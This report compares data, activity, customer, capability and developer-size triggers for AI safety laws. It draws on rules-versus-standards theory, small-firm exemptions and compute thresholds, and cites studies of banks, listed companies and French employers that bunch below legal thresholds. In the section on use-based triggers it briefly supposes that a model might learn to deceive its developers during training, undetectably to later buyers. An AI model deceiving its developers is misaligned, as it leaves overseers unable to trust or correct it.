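# Data, activity, customer and capability triggers for AI safety obligations

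## What a trigger is and the four kinds

A law on AI safety sets out what it requires, such as a safety test before release or a report to the government after an accident, and whom it applies to. A trigger is a fact that makes the law apply to a system or a company, such as that a program handles medical records or that an employer uses it to screen job applicants. Lawmakers can base a trigger on the data a system learned from or handles, the activity people use it for, the customers it serves, or what it can do. This report considers which of these facts a law should use, whatever the law then requires.

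The term "artificial intelligence" is not enough on its own to define which systems a rule covers. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, found that the definitions computer scientists, lawyers and governments use are vague and much too broad, since most would include a program that plays games. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers such harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses cases it ought to cover. Schuett advised starting with the risk and defining a law's scope by how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do.

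### The four triggers

A data trigger depends on the data that a system learned from or handles. Under California's data-breach law, for example, whether a company must notify people depends on which types of information about them it has lost. The legislature has added types to the list several times as new threats appeared, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of experts wrote for the state's governor. In AI, the clearest example was a reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Bullock and colleagues (2024) set out in full in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Companies had to report on very large models of any kind, but the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses. The threshold lapsed when President Trump rescinded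 the order, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes.

An activity trigger applies an obligation based on what something is used for. Under one program of the US Clean Air Act, a chemical plant needs a permit once it could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, while a facility outside the program's listed industries needs one only at 250 tons. Similarly, DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act classes tools for choosing job candidates or deciding on promotions as high-risk, however simple their technology.

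A customer trigger depends on who the customers are or how many there are. American law limits lead in products for children 12 and under to 100 parts per million. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For AI, an annex to the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Regulators weigh that impact when they decide whether the model needs closer supervision.

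Capability triggers depend on what a system can do, whether somebody has tested it or only inferred it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of operations per second a machine could perform. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, and when the measure went out of date the controls did little for several years, as Bullock and colleagues recount. Article 51, as published by the European Commission, applies the strictest tier of EU duties for general-purpose AI models (those able to do many different tasks) to models with "high impact capabilities".

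### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Testing what a model can do is slow and can't be completed until the model has been built. Legislators have therefore mostly used a proxy that is easier to measure, usually training compute, which is the total number of calculations performed to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

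The thresholds in laws are far above that. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 such chips running nonstop at full speed would reach in a little over five weeks. California's is 10^26, ten times as much.

The case for using compute rests on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that it has practical advantages that better proxies lack. A developer budgets for compute and so knows the figure roughly before training starts. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design.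 A developer who cuts compute to avoid the trigger, while keeping the same methods, ends up with a weaker model, whereas a test score is easier to lower on purpose. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold spares small firms. At 2024 rental prices, on assumptions they describe as optimistic, a 10^25-operation run cost about $7 million and a 10^26-operation run about $70 million.

They conclude from this that compute should serve as a first filter. A developer that crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions it must take. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but objects that the laws it surveys impose no duties based on the compute a model uses after training.

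### The size of the developer

Many laws add a developer-size condition, which tests the maker's revenue or spending. It is easily confused with a customer trigger, which depends on who buys or uses the system. Even a two-person company might have 50 million users. Banking law has long used size conditions, and American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. In AI, California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

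Size is usually an extra condition added to another trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make it the main trigger. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They point out that some dangers do not come from any particular model. For example, a company may protect a valuable algorithm poorly or hire a saboteur. They also expect the list of big spenders to change more slowly than the technology.

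Firms might split themselves up to stay under the spending threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. They admit that under-inclusion is harder to answer, because a spending threshold will miss firms well behind the leaders if dangerous capabilities spread to them. *The California Report* makes a related point about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an influential model while small. It adds that general measures of size would cover very large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. This last objection applies more to headcount or total revenue than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, which counts only spending on AI.

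### "Or", "and" and presumptions

Most laws combine conditions, and whether they use "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. In May 2024, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that year, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* one that could be expected to perform about as well as such a model. The final version dropped the performance clause and covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Bullock and colleagues explain that the "or" version would have kept covering capable models as training grew more efficient, while the "and" version would have stopped covering some models as computing grew cheaper. They judged that the change made no difference at first, since a 10^26 FLOP training run then cost more than $100 million. On Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million, the final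 version would have excluded some models from the start.

The joining word also changes how a firm can avoid a rule. If conditions are joined by "and", the firm can avoid the rule by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail. If they are joined by "or", it has to check all of them and stay under every one. But "and" is useful for keeping a rule narrow. Schuett's example is a rule for facial recognition *and* law enforcement *and* a particular training method, which leaves out the many systems that share only one of those features. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the opposite problem of missing narrow systems that are dangerous in one field. It suggests that any one of several thresholds could be sufficient, with one for general ability and others for specific risks.

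A rebuttable presumption is softer than either. A system that meets the condition counts as covered unless its maker shows that it should not, which shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. The EU's 10^25 threshold works this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the model is not among the most advanced.

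### Three tests for a trigger

Triggers can be compared on three tests: ease of gaming, coverage and compliance cost. A trigger is easy to game if a company can cheaply change a product, a label or a measurement to stay outside the rule without making anything safer. A developer that trains a weaker model to stay below a compute threshold is not gaming the rule in this sense, because the danger has also gone down. Coverage is whether the rule reaches the dangerous cases, and how many harmless ones it also includes. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on the California draft, proposed similar criteria: how closely a proxy follows risk, how hard it is to circumvent, and how reliably a company can predict that a rule will apply to it.

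That last criterion is an easily overlooked part of compliance cost. Before a company spends anything on meeting a rule, it has to find out whether the rule applies. Bullock and colleagues observe that if the answer is unclear, some firms will do more than they need to out of caution and others will break the law by accident. Even a compute total can be ambiguous. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that produced artificial training data, and whether a run that crashed and restarted counts twice. Activity triggers can also be unclear. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have covered AI that materially affected access to jobs, and on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small firm that merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

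Triggers also differ in when they can be measured. *The California Report* notes that a developer can estimate compute before training, but gets test results after training and sees the effects on users only after release. A duty on handling training data makes little sense if the company learns it is covered a year after training ended.

### Two imagined products

Suppose a start-up of eight people licenses a large language model from a leading AI company, fine-tunes it on a few thousand answers written by nurses, and sells subscriptions to a health-advice chatbot. Users describe their symptoms and upload blood tests. Suppose also that a small laboratory trains a model on virus sequences to help vaccine designers anticipate mutations. Training takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which 100 A100 chips could supply in about eleven weeks. The laboratory shares the model with a dozen research groups.

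| Trigger | Health-advice chatbot | Virus-sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fires on health records | Fires on biological sequences |
| Activity | Fires if the law lists health advice | Does not fire on hiring, lending or medical care |
| Customer | Fires if the law protects children or patients and they use it; too few users for a size line | Does not fire |
| Capability, by compute | Falls on the maker of the underlying model | Does not fire at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP |
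| Capability, by direct test | Depends mostly on the underlying model | Could fire, if somebody runs the right test |

The chatbot's risks are bad advice and leaked records, which data and activity triggers address directly. A rule on AI that talks to people would also cover it; the European Commission says that the EU's transparency duties apply to AI agents meant to interact with the public. The compute used to train the underlying model may be enormous, but another company did that training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a model-maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and training on a few thousand nurses' answers uses far less than that. If the start-up doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a model in the strictest tier, according to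 the law firm Freshfields. A start-up that knows about the rule can therefore easily check whether it applies.

The virus model is nearly the reverse case, with 1/500 of the compute in California's threshold. That compute would cost about $140,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. SB 53 would not cover the model even if it used more compute, because the law covers only models with broad training data and general output. The model exceeds the Commission's lower guideline for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, but that guideline is meant for models that produce language, images or video. The main definition in the 2023 executive order named biological weapons among its concerns, but it required broad data and tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Only the order's separate threshold for biological data would have applied.

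An activity trigger also fails here, because the declared use is vaccine research and anyone planning to misuse the model would declare the same. Directly testing whether the model can help design a more dangerous virus would measure the actual risk most closely. But someone first needs a reason to test a small model from a small laboratory, and with the biological-data trigger gone, no other trigger in these laws provides one.

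## What theory says about where to draw the line

A legislature could cover a small laboratory's virus-sequence model in two ways. It could set a numerical threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, as the 2023 executive order did, so that the laboratory knows before training whether the law applies. Or it could cover any model that seriously endangers public health, and leave a regulator or court to decide later whether this one does. Legal scholars call the first approach a rule and the second a standard.

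### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by whether officials decide what the law requires before anyone acts, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. In this account, a rule takes more work to write because officials have to settle the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to apply because each company has to predict the answer and a judge then has to decide it in each case. Companies are also more likely to comply when they can easily look up what the law requires.

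The number of companies therefore matters. Suppose a regulator would spend $5 million working out a good line, and each company would otherwise spend $200,000 on lawyers to predict how a standard applies to it. The rule pays for itself once it covers 25 companies. By that arithmetic, lawmakers have often used rules where standards would be cheaper, and standards where rules would be. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and those firms get a precise compute threshold, while Texas's HB 1709 would have left a great many employers to work out what "material impact" meant. The best defence of a precise threshold at the frontier is that a court may not decide what a standard requires until after the harm is done. That is too late for an epidemic, which a court can't remedy with compensation as it can a rejected job application.

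Kaplow also separated when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, since a rule can be intricate. Compute thresholds are less simple than they look because training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that models will keep learning after release, in which case counting all the compute used to run them would make the threshold nearly meaningless. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a small model below the threshold. A legislature would have to decide in advance whether that origin makes the small model covered.

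Thresholds of 10^25 operations, 45 million users or $500 million in revenue are clearly rules. Lists of data types mostly work like rules too, although the 2023 order's phrase "primarily biological sequence data" left some room for argument. Activity triggers are harder to classify because a law may list hiring and lending by name, which looks like a rule, but apply only where the software has a "material" effect on the outcome, which is a standard. Direct capability triggers are nearly always standards. For example, the 2023 order's main definition covered models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security.

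Some laws combine a broad description with technical conditions. As Bullock and colleagues explain, the order gave a broad description, told the Commerce Department to write and update technical conditions, and set compute thresholds to use in the meantime. An agency can revise such conditions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but companies have more grounds for challenging an agency's definition in court than one in a statute.

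Another advantage of standards is that they let regulators learn what safety measures cost, which companies usually know and regulators usually don't. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. Under a rule, it has to set the requirement based on its prior guess about their costs. Under a standard, it can first watch what the banks do, infer their costs, and then set the requirement. Banks that guessed the requirement too low have to make expensive corrections, but if there are many banks and none is large, the better-informed requirement is often worth it.

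The result can reverse when one bank dominates. Suppose a precaution is worth $10 million to the public, and a company could build it in from the start for $8 million or add it later for $13 million. Under a rule, the regulator requires it from the start, while under a standard, the company can leave it out and wait for the regulator to decide. By then the precaution costs more than it is worth, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is much closer to this case than to one with many small banks.

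That favours rules for the largest developers, though less strongly than the model implies, because Kotowski and colleagues assume that every firm obeys a rule and that none can arrange its affairs to fall outside it. This assumption leaves out the main weakness of using a rule as a law's trigger.

### When to exempt small firms

Lawmakers usually justify exemptions for small firms by the fixed cost of compliance. A $500,000 audit might bankrupt a company of eight people but would be a minor expense for a large one. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, found that fixed costs do not justify exemptions so easily.

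In his model, firms differ in efficiency and each unit of output harms outsiders. Regulation lowers the harm per unit, but a regulated firm pays a fixed cost plus a cost for every unit it makes. Firms that produce no more than a set quantity are exempt. The most efficient firms produce well above that quantity and comply, while the least efficient produce less than it, as they would have anyway. The firms in between produce exactly the maximum exempt quantity, and some of them have cut their output to qualify.

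Raising the exemption has two effects on welfare. Some regulated firms drop to the line, which changes the harm they cause by

h_N × q_E − h_R × q_R

where h_N and h_R are the harm per unit without and with regulation, q_E is the exempt quantity and q_R is what the firm made while regulated. Suppose regulation cuts harm from 3 to 1 per unit and the firm was making 100 units, for a total harm of 100. If it drops to an exemption line at 20 units, the harm falls to 60. If the line is at 60 units, the harm rises to 180. Firms already sitting at the line also expand as it rises, which adds to their profits and to the harm they do.

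Compliance costs do not enter either effect directly. A firm that is just willing to drop below the line gives up as much profit as it saves in compliance costs, so its saving is no net gain to society. These costs matter only by changing which firms are close to indifferent about dropping below the line. Kaplow therefore shows that the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is, and that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption. This happens when unregulated output is so harmful that society is better off without the firms that could survive only if exempt.

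Kaplow adds that fines and lawsuits work poorly against small firms, which often cannot pay for the damage they do. In the journal version, Kaplow (2019) also notes that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption attracts harmful activity to them.

Kaplow's model fits some AI products better than others. If a health chatbot gives bad advice at a steady rate, its harm grows with the number of users, much as Kaplow assumes, so a small provider does little harm. The virus-sequence model is different because one misuse could do enormous harm, even though only a dozen research groups have it. Exempting its maker for being small would save perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars without reducing that risk.

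### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Bullock and colleagues argue that definitions with nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. They cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Errors also multiply along the chain. Suppose 90% of dangerous models are highly capable and 80% of those exceed the compute threshold. If no other dangerous model exceeds it, the threshold catches only 72% of dangerous models. It also catches harmless ones, because some large models are mediocre and some highly capable models are hard to misuse.

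The link between compute and capability weakened visibly in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this kind also improve when they get more time to think about a question, which uses compute after training. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together as a team, and a threshold could miss the danger because each model would fall below it.

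OpenAI had found a way to reach the same ability with less training compute, and may not have been trying to avoid any law. A developer that did want to stay below a threshold could use the same method. It could also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and argue that the stronger model's compute doesn't count. *The California Report* lists distillation among the practices that complicate compute accounting.

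Capability is only loosely linked to risk for other reasons too. How much harm a capable model does depends on who can obtain it and how widely people use it, and a compute total measures neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that owns both a powerful autonomous agent with no knowledge of unpublished data on biological threats and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the combination might not be.

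Testing directly for dangerous abilities would remove the need to infer them from compute. But it would also give developers a reason not to look for these abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on developers' own research for much of what it knows about these dangers. A first filter like the one Heim and Koessler propose, based on compute or spending, would reduce the problem because the duty to test would not depend on what the developer had already found.

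### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report* sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its effect on the public. The table lists these beside the triggers used in this report.

| Threshold | Example | Corresponding trigger | When a developer can know | The California group's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Developer-size condition | Before training | Generally undesirable if it ignores how the AI industry works |
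| Cost | Training compute | Capability, by proxy | Before training, as an estimate | Not to be used alone |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Capability, by direct test | After training | Promising if the tests are trustworthy |
| Impact | Number of commercial users, or use in hiring | Customer or activity | After release | Promising, but hard to observe |

The table has no separate row for the kind of data a model was trained on. Dataset size would count as a cost, but size doesn't distinguish a dataset of recipes from an equally large dataset of virus genomes.

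The group's main advice is to match the threshold to the law's purpose. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can count employees, as American workplace-safety rules do in partly exempting businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records. If they want to prevent misuse, they should look at tests of the relevant abilities. If they are concerned about widespread disruption, they should look at how many people use a model and for what.

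Practical difficulties can override that advice. Outsiders can rerun a risk test to check a company's claim, but they can verify training compute only if somebody monitors the data centres, and they may have no way to check the size of a dataset. The group warns against letting companies decide privately whether a law covers them, citing a New York AI rule that many companies showed no sign of following.

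The group also wants regulators to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value, and it favours compute only as a first filter, if at all. Its case for flexibility is strong given how quickly compute lost accuracy. But by Kaplow's reasoning, a company that expects the metric to change cannot plan around it and has to predict the regulator's next decision, much as it would under a standard.

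### Making the developer the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a trigger based on a company's spending on advanced AI, which avoids most of the questions about what counts as a model. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because an AI service changes constantly and its safety depends on continued monitoring. It makes sense to regulate each drug, since a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. But a bank can quickly make a safe product risky by managing it badly, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution.

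A simple duty to disclose risks before releasing a new model illustrates the difference. A developer may adjust an existing model, connect it to new software or combine it with another model, and a law that applies model by model has to define which of these changes produce a new one. If every small adjustment counts, the paperwork becomes absurd, but a more lenient definition may miss an important change. Under the spending trigger, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions made between those dates, whatever it called them.

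Such a duty would cover systems that the public never sees. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company using a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The danger in that case may come partly from the company's other software and staff.

Courts and bank regulators could probably see through a company's attempt to split itself up to stay under the threshold. Classifying the spending may cause more trouble. The sample clause counts research and development with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable AI, so applying the numerical rule depends on a standard. A developer spending $1.1 billion a year might relabel some of it as product engineering to stay under the threshold, but one spending $20 billion could not plausibly relabel enough to matter.

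The small firm with a dangerous model is a much more serious problem. Training the virus-sequence model would cost roughly one seven-thousandth of the proposed spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading developers would still need special supervision even if dangerous abilities spread to small firms. That is right, but it leaves the small firms unregulated, and they admit they "do not have any very good answer" for those firms. They mention a separate scheme for risky firms behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them. They also mention restricting possession of powerful models, but fear this would threaten personal liberty. They are more comfortable with heavy public spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

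They also describe a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. SB 53 is similar, but adds a revenue condition to its compute threshold. The hybrid covers a company's security and internal governance as well as its models, but it still uses compute as the trigger and so has all the weaknesses of that proxy. It would cover a model trained with less compute than the threshold only if the same company had also trained one above it.

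### Making the use the trigger

Frazier and Reddie (2025) take the opposite approach in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, comparing experienced drivers taking Ford F-150 pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The trucks are heavier and more powerful, but the Fiats are plainly more dangerous, and speed limits apply to both.

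They would look at what a system is for and whether its training data suits that purpose. A medical model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may give unreliable answers in a rural African clinic, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Further training can adjust the model's behaviour, but they think it cannot fully correct a mismatch between the original data and the use. They propose that developers disclose where their data came from, how old it is and which fields it covers, so that an industry body or a government institute can rate the model for particular uses, much as the video-game industry rates games by age.

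This is a good account of many ordinary failures, and it deals with the health chatbot better than a compute threshold or a spending trigger would. Some of the comparison with existing law is less convincing. Frazier and Reddie group the EU AI Act with laws that treat compute as a proxy for risk, which is true of its strictest tier for general-purpose models but not of its high-risk list, which is based on use. The car analogy is also incomplete, because drivers of very heavy trucks in the United States need a special licence however slowly they drive.

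Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest objection to use-based rules is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the product. A model might learn to deceive its developers during training, and a hospital or bank that later buys access to it would have little chance of detecting the fault. Legislators would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of AI while new uses are still appearing. And because far more organisations use AI than build it, the paperwork may cost more in total even if each form is short.

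Frazier and Reddie disagree with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than their papers' titles suggest. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could trigger a closer look at a model's data and intended uses, and that it may be informative for models used in synthetic biology. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal doesn't cover single-purpose systems, such as those that process insurance claims. A legislature could adopt a use trigger for those systems and a spending trigger for the largest developers without contradicting either pair, but neither trigger would cover the virus-sequence model.

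### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems and 10 of them are dangerous. A narrow trigger covers 28 systems, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A broad trigger covers 300 and includes all 10. Compliance costs developers $1 million for each covered system.

The narrow trigger costs $28 million in total, or $3.5 million for each dangerous system it catches. The broad one costs $300 million, or $30 million per system. These averages obscure the choice, which is whether to spend an extra $272 million to catch two more dangerous systems, at $136 million each.

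Suppose three of the eight developers caught by the narrow trigger get below its line without making their systems safer. The narrow trigger then covers 25 systems and catches five. If the broad trigger still catches all ten, moving to it costs an extra $275 million and catches five more, at $55 million each.

The result depends on how the three systems avoid the narrow trigger. If the same method also avoids the broad trigger, the broad trigger loses those three systems too and again catches only two more than the narrow one. If the developers get below the line by making their systems safe, only seven dangerous systems remain, and there is little extra reason to broaden the law.

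| What the three developers do | Narrow: covered, caught | Broad: covered, caught | Extra cost | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28, 8 | 300, 10 | $272 million | $136 million |
| Escape the narrow trigger only | 25, 5 | 300, 10 | $275 million | $55 million |
| Escape both triggers | 25, 5 | 297, 7 | $272 million | $136 million |
| Make their systems safe | 25, 5 | 300, 7 | $275 million | $137.5 million |

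Whether $136 million is too much depends on how much harm catching a system prevents. If it prevents $50 million of harm on average, the narrow trigger is better in every row, and if it prevents $1 billion, the broad trigger is. At $100 million, the broad trigger is worth its cost only if developers can avoid the narrow one but not the broad one.

These averages have to include the chance that nothing goes wrong. SB 1047 addressed events that kill many people or cause more than $500 million in damage. Suppose each dangerous system might cause one event of exactly $500 million, and covering the system would prevent it. If no developer avoids either trigger, the broad trigger is worth its cost when the chance of that event is above about 27% per system. If three developers escape the narrow trigger but not the broad one, that threshold falls to 11%. For a $50 billion catastrophe, the thresholds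 are about 0.27% and 0.11%. If compliance prevents the event only half the time, all these percentages double.

Where to draw the line also depends on what the law requires. A legislature could require a $50,000 test for all 300 systems and impose the full $1 million duty only on those that fail. If the 10 dangerous systems and 20 harmless ones failed, the total cost would be $45 million. That is $17 million more than under the narrow trigger, or $8.5 million for each additional dangerous system caught. This approach depends on whether such a test exists and whether developers can fool it.

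Where to draw the line depends on numbers that theory cannot supply. If 20 systems were dangerous, and the broad trigger caught all of them while the narrow one caught 8, each additional one caught would cost about $23 million instead of $136 million. If instead compliance cost $100,000 per system, the $136 million would fall to $13.6 million. Theory also cannot establish how much avoidance to expect, since Kotowski and colleagues assume there is none and Kaplow assumes that firms respond to the line in whatever way is most profitable. Only observing companies near a legal line can show how many would avoid the obligations, and how many of those would become safer in the process.

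## Studies of firms close to a legal line

AI laws are too new, and cover too few companies, to show how common avoidance is. Older laws give better evidence, because thousands of banks, listed companies and employers have had to decide whether to cross a numerical threshold.

### How bunching reveals avoidance

Suppose a law applies to companies with 50 or more employees. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, so if 100 companies have 45 employees and 70 have 55, about 86 should have 49 and 83 should have 50. If 150 companies instead have 49 employees and 40 have 50, economists have good reason to think that some are deliberately staying under the threshold. They call this pile-up bunching. To rule out a coincidence, they check whether it existed before the law and whether it also appears at round numbers that have no legal meaning.

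The shortage of companies just above the threshold helps economists estimate how much the law costs them. A company that would otherwise employ 51 people loses little by stopping at 49, while one that would otherwise employ 200 would lose most of its business. At some size in between, a company would lose as much by shrinking as by complying. Larger companies comply, so the shortage ends at about that size. If economists can work out how much profit a company of that size would lose by shrinking, they also know what complying would cost it. They call this a revealed-preference estimate because it relies on what companies do instead of what they say in surveys.

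### Banks near $10 billion

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) studied American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to test every year whether they could survive a crisis, accept a cap on debit-card fees and report to a new consumer regulator. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced stricter capital requirements and had to plan for their own collapse.

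Before the Act, there were 109 banks with assets of $10–11 billion for every 100 with $9–10 billion. Afterwards, there were 42 for every 100. The researchers found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began.

They calculated the cost of crossing a threshold, as a share of the bank's profit, from

1 − (1 + ln(N/L)) / (N/L)

where L is the threshold and N is the size that the indifferent bank would have chosen without the law. For the $10 billion threshold they estimated N at just under $11 billion, which gives a cost of 0.41% of annual profit. The figure is small because a bank that shrinks gives up its least profitable business first. Cutting assets from $11 billion to $10 billion removes 9% of the bank but only about 0.4% of its profit. If N were $12 billion, the formula would give about 1.5%, so doubling the gap more than triples the cost.

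Crossing $50 billion added another 0.11%. For a bank of that size, the two increases together came to about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Surveys of banks had produced much higher figures, from 1.8% to 9.9% of profits. Banks have a reason to exaggerate in such surveys, because high estimates help them argue for weaker rules.

Alvero and colleagues also compared the expenses of banks above and below $10 billion, and found almost no difference. That method misses costs that don't appear as expenses, such as holding more capital. It is also misleading if the banks for which the rules would be most expensive have already moved below the threshold. When Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the cost estimated from bunching fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion, which supports the bunching estimate.

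Most of the avoidance came from banks that would have been only slightly above the threshold. A bank that would naturally have $40 billion in assets doesn't shrink to $10 billion to avoid a cost of 0.41% of its profit. A bank that sells $900 million of securities to get below $10 billion avoids the annual test but doesn't become much safer, because it keeps the same managers and much the same loans.

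### Listed companies near $75 million

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls, which are the checks that keep their accounts accurate. It also requires an outside auditor to confirm the assessment, but this second requirement has applied only to companies whose "public float", the market value of the shares that insiders don't own, is at least $75 million (Dharmapala 2016, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*).

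Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies on either side of a $75 million threshold, below which they could delay complying. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but their audit fees roughly doubled. On balance, compliance lowered the market value of small companies, so investors apparently thought the extra checks were worth less than they cost. Share prices would not reflect any benefit to people who owned no shares, such as greater trust in the stock market as a whole.

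Comparing companies just above and below a threshold is fair only if chance determines which side they fall on, and some companies clearly chose their side. Compared with similar companies, those trying to stay small invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. Some of these choices damaged their businesses. One remedy is to group companies by their size before they knew about the rule.

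Weber and Yang, in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), found that companies near the threshold became about 19% more likely to raise money by borrowing. Selling new shares to the public adds to a company's float, while borrowing does not. Borrowing to stay under the threshold is gaming in the strict sense, because a company that borrows $10 million can grow as fast as one that sells $10 million of shares, and its investors need accurate accounts just as much.

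### French employers near 50 workers

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. They found more companies than expected with about 46 to 49 employees, and fewer than expected with 50 to about 58.

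They also found fewer companies than expected at every larger size. Avoidance of the threshold can't explain this, since a company that would otherwise employ 300 people gains nothing by employing 280. They concluded that the duties also raise the cost of each worker by the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages. The total loss to the French economy came to 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

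These figures depend heavily on the economic model. The 2.3% figure is based on one assumed rate at which companies become less productive as they grow. When Garicano and colleagues tried other rates, the implied tax ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

A more basic problem is that the companies reported their own headcounts. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the workers from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of companies just below 50 real employees had declared too few workers, and this share jumped to about 70% at the threshold. Companies with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is not a pattern honest mistakes would produce.

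Companies could leave a few workers off the tax form with almost no consequences, because the headcount did not affect their tax bill and officials did not penalise errors. But it was often the only public figure for a company's size, so unions and employees used it to judge whether the company owed them a works council. The share of companies with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the real headcount did.

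Garicano and colleagues had considered whether companies were underreporting their workers, and thought this could not explain much because France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and workers are hard to hide. Companies just below the threshold also had longer working hours and more investment per worker, which looked like real efforts to grow without hiring. However, a company that declares only 49 of its 52 workers will also appear to invest more per worker, and inspectors would have done little to prevent this if none of them checked the number of workers declared on the tax form.

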